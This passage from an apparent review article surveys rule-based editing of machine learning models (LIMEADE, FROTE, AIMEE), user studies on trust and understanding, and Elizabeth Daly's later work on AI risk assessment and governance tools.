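*LIMEADE* (Lee, Downey and colleagues, 2020) turned advice into training cases before FROTE did. It lets a user react to one feature in an explanation. For instance, someone using a system that recommends scientific papers can ask for more about "agents". LIMEADE then finds or creates examples with that feature, labels them as wanted or unwanted, and retrains the model. Examples closer to the one that prompted the advice can count for more, since "BERT" means a language model in a computing paper but may be a gene in a biology paper. A FROTE rule doesn't need this weighting because its clause states exactly where the rule applies, but the user has to know enough to specify those conditions.

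Lee and colleagues compared advice with plain labels, which the FROTE experiments didn't do. They trained classifiers for 20 kinds of object on one positive and one negative image each, then added two more images. The extra images raised accuracy by 8.21 percentage points on average with labels alone, and by 9.33 points with simulated advice about which part of each image mattered. When the classifiers started with ten examples, the advice made no significant difference. FROTE's gains also shrank as the training data covered more of the rule, so both methods seem to help most where data are scarce.

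They also tested the paper recommender with 21 people, who each built one feed by rating papers and another by rating both papers and topics. All 21 felt more in control with topic ratings, and 17 trusted that version more. The four who commented on how strongly a topic rating affected the feed all found it too strong. LIMEADE has no equivalent of FROTE's check on each batch. When participants rated recommendations without knowing which feed they came from, the two feeds did not differ significantly in quality, and the averages slightly favoured the one built without topic ratings.

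## Tests with real users and the move into AI governance

The Overlay and FROTE experiments used programs to supply every correction, so they didn't test whether people would misread the rules or get frustrated with a confusing screen. Daly's group built AIMEE (AI Model Explorer and Editor) to let people edit rules themselves, and demonstrated it at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021.

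### AIMEE

The demonstration paper *AIMEE* (2022) addresses the lender's problem, in which a model has to follow new rules before any new data exist. The same problem comes up in claims management. The user edits rules that summarise the current model, and AIMEE retrains the model on relabelled and synthetic cases, as FROTE does. It then shows how the decision boundaries have moved and compares the old and new models in readable terms.

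A developer at the lender could change the minimum age, retrain the model, and check that it now approves 28-year-olds with the right income and degree. The comparison is just as useful for finding changes that nobody asked for. For example, retraining might also alter some decisions about 50-year-olds, which the developer couldn't tell from the edited rule.

AIMEE also lets users explore the whole model's rules before they edit anything, while a loan officer using Overlay sees one application and one rule at a time. Teso and colleagues warn that explanations of single cases may lead a person to trust a model whose logic is wrong elsewhere if the cases they see are unrepresentative.

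The researchers then tested AIMEE in two studies with a total of 23 AI specialists, reported in *AIMEE* (2023). They wanted to know whether rules would spare these specialists from changing individual rows of data. Participants interpreted the rules correctly, saw both benefits and drawbacks in working with them, and described ways that rules could help people collaborate on a model. Collaboration matters for a lender, because the person who trains the model seldom sets the lending policy. Both the developer and the policy's owner can read a rule, but a few hundred altered rows of training data would mean little to either.

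The researchers call the work exploratory, and 23 people are too few to estimate how often developers misread rules. The participants also knew machine learning, whereas Daly's group designed Overlay and FROTE for domain experts, who may know far more about lending but be far less aware of what a simplified set of rules leaves out.

### Satisfaction, trust and understanding

In *Building Trust in Interactive Machine Learning via User Contributed Interpretable Rules*, Guo, Daly and colleagues (2022) used BRCG to explain a model of a familiar game, tic-tac-toe. People could correct the model visually or by creating, editing or removing rules. According to Teso and colleagues' summary of the study, being able to interact with the system made people more satisfied with it.

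Tic-tac-toe is about the easiest possible test for this approach because anyone can check a rule like "X holds the top row, so X has won" at a glance. Lending policy has no such obvious right answers. Satisfaction is also different from trust, despite the paper's title.

An experiment at the University of Florida gives another reason for caution about trust. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) analysed the responses of 153 people who reviewed a system that supposedly found human faces in photographs. The researchers had invented the system and drawn the boxes around the faces themselves, including the mistakes, which let them control exactly how accurate it appeared.

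Each participant went through three rounds of 30 photographs. One group could delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from the corrections between rounds, and added a 45-second pause for the supposed update. The other group only marked each result as right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers at the end. Within each group, some people saw accuracy rise from 70% to 80% to 90%, some saw it stay at 80%, and some saw it fall from 90% to 80% to 70%. All three patterns contained 18 mistakes in 90 photographs, so they differed only in when the mistakes appeared.

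In Honeycutt and colleagues' study, people who could correct the system trusted it less and thought it less accurate than people who could not, regardless of how its accuracy changed. The researchers had expected corrections to raise trust when the system improved and lower it otherwise, because research on human teams had found that people trust a leader more if the leader considers their input and less if the leader ignores it. The effects were modest. Whether someone could make corrections accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust and 3.5% of the variation in how far off their accuracy estimates were.

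Participants noticed the trend in accuracy. Among those who made corrections, people who saw the system improve were more confident that it was using their input than people who saw it stay level. But the researchers found no significant effect of the trend on trust.

The researchers suggest that correcting mistakes makes people remember them better, because fixing a wrong box takes more work than confirming a correct one. The extra work may also have annoyed people. Another explanation is that only the correcting group expected the system to learn, so they could see each new mistake as a failure to learn as well as a failure to find a face. The experiment can't separate the effects of effort and expectation, because the same group both made corrections and expected improvement.

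Low ratings also don't always mean that people will abandon a system. Honeycutt and colleagues cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), who found that people were more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could correct its errors. They also note that everyone in their own correcting group had to give feedback on every photograph, while many real systems make feedback optional. A loan officer who edits a rule once a year, after a policy change, would have a very different experience from someone who redraws boxes for 15 minutes.

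*Editable XAI* (2026), a paper from the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, comes closer to Daly's setting because its participants edited rules. In hour-long video sessions, the researchers first gave 14 people from a local university a basic rule editor. Participants chose attributes from a list and built a rule by dragging or typing. They had to understand and agree with their rule while trying to make it more accurate. Those aims can conflict because the writer may not believe the rule that best fits the data. The researchers then trained a model using each person's rules and tested how well that person could predict the model's answers, which measures understanding more directly than a rating does.

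The main system, CoExplain, followed from these sessions. In a study with 43 participants, people who could edit explanations understood the model better than people who could only read them, and the model was better aligned with their own view of the task. This was true of both editable versions tested. Better alignment is expected when people can change the model to suit themselves, so the gain in understanding is more informative.

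These findings are compatible with the Florida experiment because the tasks were so different. A new box corrects one photograph but doesn't help anyone learn why the detector missed the face. Editing a rule requires a person to think about what the model relies on. The face detector was also fake, so corrections had no effect on it. It therefore couldn't meet two of the eight principles for interactive systems that Teso and colleagues list from earlier work by Kulesza and colleagues. One is always to honour feedback, because people may stop giving it once it is disregarded. The other is to show users what effect their feedback has had.

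AIMEE's comparison of the old and new models follows the second of these principles. FROTE follows the first only in part, because its check on each batch may allow the retrained model to contradict the user's rule for some applicants. Some of the other principles conflict. For example, an explanation should leave out nothing important but should not overwhelm the reader, and the users of BP Connector had disagreed about how much was too much. Teso and colleagues know of no general method that satisfies all eight.

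The studies also measured different outcomes. Someone can like having control over a model and understand it better after editing it, but trust it less after finding its mistakes. That loss of trust would be good for a lender whose model is out of date.

### Rules that others can review

Because feedback rules are readable, an organisation can review them before retraining and keep a log of the changes. But because the rules are easy to edit, they are also easy to misuse, as Alkan and colleagues noted in the FROTE paper. A model builder could introduce bias by writing a rule that rejects applicants from certain districts, and FROTE would generate training cases for it just as it would for a legitimate policy. FROTE's score does not prevent this, because it rewards agreement with any rule.

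The log matters more for FROTE than for Overlay. Overlay stores each rule outside the model, where an auditor can find and delete it. FROTE retrains the model, which spreads the rule's influence through the model's parameters. To remove it, the lender would have to train again on the original data. Without a log or a copy of the altered data, an auditor might not learn that anyone had written the rule. Overlay also better satisfies another of the eight principles, easy reversal.

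Someone reading the rules would still miss some of the harm. A condition on occupation can look neutral yet exclude far more women than men, and retraining can change decisions that no rule covers. Nair, Mattetti and colleagues (2021), in *What Changed? Interpretable Model Comparison*, offer a way to look for such changes. The user supplies two binary classifiers built for the same task, such as last year's loan model and this year's. The method approximates each with Boolean rules, matches similar rules, and highlights the differences. An auditor might learn that "age > 30" has become "age > 26", or that a rule about self-employed applicants has disappeared, even if both models are 90% accurate overall.

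Two rule sets can also differ by chance, because of small random variations in training or rule extraction. Nair and colleagues therefore add conditions that keep the sets comparable, so that a reported difference is more likely to be real. The rules are still approximations, though, and a change that affects few applicants might not appear in either set.

In *Interactive Human-Centric Bias Mitigation* (2024), Vejsbjerg, Daly and colleagues ask users to judge the effects of an edit instead of writing one. Many algorithms can reduce bias in a classifier, but they use different definitions of bias and affect different groups of people. A lender could equalise approval rates for men and women by approving more women or by rejecting more men, and both approaches could get the same fairness score. The demonstration shows users which groups each algorithm affects. Users give feedback on these effects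 and get a model-building process that fits their goals more closely.

### From correcting a model to assessing its risks

Daly's later projects assess whether a model suits a particular use and what could go wrong, a step that comes before any correction. In *Usage Governance Advisor* (2025), Daly, Rooney and colleagues present a system that uses a description of the intended use to identify and prioritise the risks. It also recommends benchmarks and assessments, and proposes ways to reduce the risks. For example, it might advise a bank planning a chatbot for loan customers to test whether the underlying model reveals personal information.

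IBM's AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue that names and describes the risks of AI systems, provides the common vocabulary that such advice needs. In a 2025 paper, Bagehorn, Daly and others added open-source tools that link the Atlas's entries to other organisations' catalogues and to related resources. Users start from a use of AI or a risk and get back definitions and related material.

In 2024, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, including Daly, introduced Granite Guardian, a family of models that checks what people type into a language model and what it answers while the system is running. The user supplies the text and the kind of risk to look for, such as social bias or an answer that the source documents don't support. Granite Guardian returns a judgement on whether the risk is present, and the organisation using it decides what to do about it.

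Like the work on rules, these projects aim to give people who did not build a model something readable that they can act on. With Overlay or FROTE, the user changes the system's decisions by telling it what the right decision is, whereas with Usage Governance Advisor, the user describes a purpose and receives advice, and the model does not change. The earlier methods also do not carry over easily to language models, because a clause like "age > 26" needs a table with a column for age, which the text of a conversation does not have.

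### How the two lines of work are connected

The clearest link between these projects is the people who wrote the papers. All four people who wrote the Overlay paper worked on the 2021 model comparison with Dennis Wei, who also worked on BRCG and FROTE. Rahul Nair later co-wrote the bias mitigation demonstration with Daly.

The 2023 user-study paper on AIMEE, a tool for editing rules, also touches on AI governance. Its motivating problem is a model that has to comply with new rules or regulations. It cites the European Commission's 2021 proposal for regulating AI, a New York City measure on automated employment decisions, and IBM's FactSheets, a proposed format in which suppliers of AI services declare how those services were built and tested.

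Two-way influence between users and systems is also a common theme. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, describes the team's subject as "bidirectional" systems, in which users and the system influence each other, and names social networks, information systems and AI governance as applications (*Spotlight on Elizabeth Daly*, March 2026). In their 2022 overview, Teso, Daly and colleagues used almost the same word and argued that two-way communication and transparency together let people redirect a system quickly when it goes wrong. The word alone is weak evidence of continuity, though, since *Editable XAI* also has "bidirectional" in its subtitle.

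In the profile, Daly disputes the idea that responsible AI holds back innovation. She argues that it can help technologists "innovate at speed while doing the right thing" and protect people from harm as well as protect the business. Overlay fits that view fairly well because it applies an edit at once. FROTE fits it less well because repeated retraining takes time, and any review of the rules would take more.

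The profile does not explain how Daly came to work on governance. Her research on editable rules may have led her there, but that is an inference from the papers. Her position could instead explain the move, since ELLIS reports that she shapes research strategy and policy across IBM Research worldwide.
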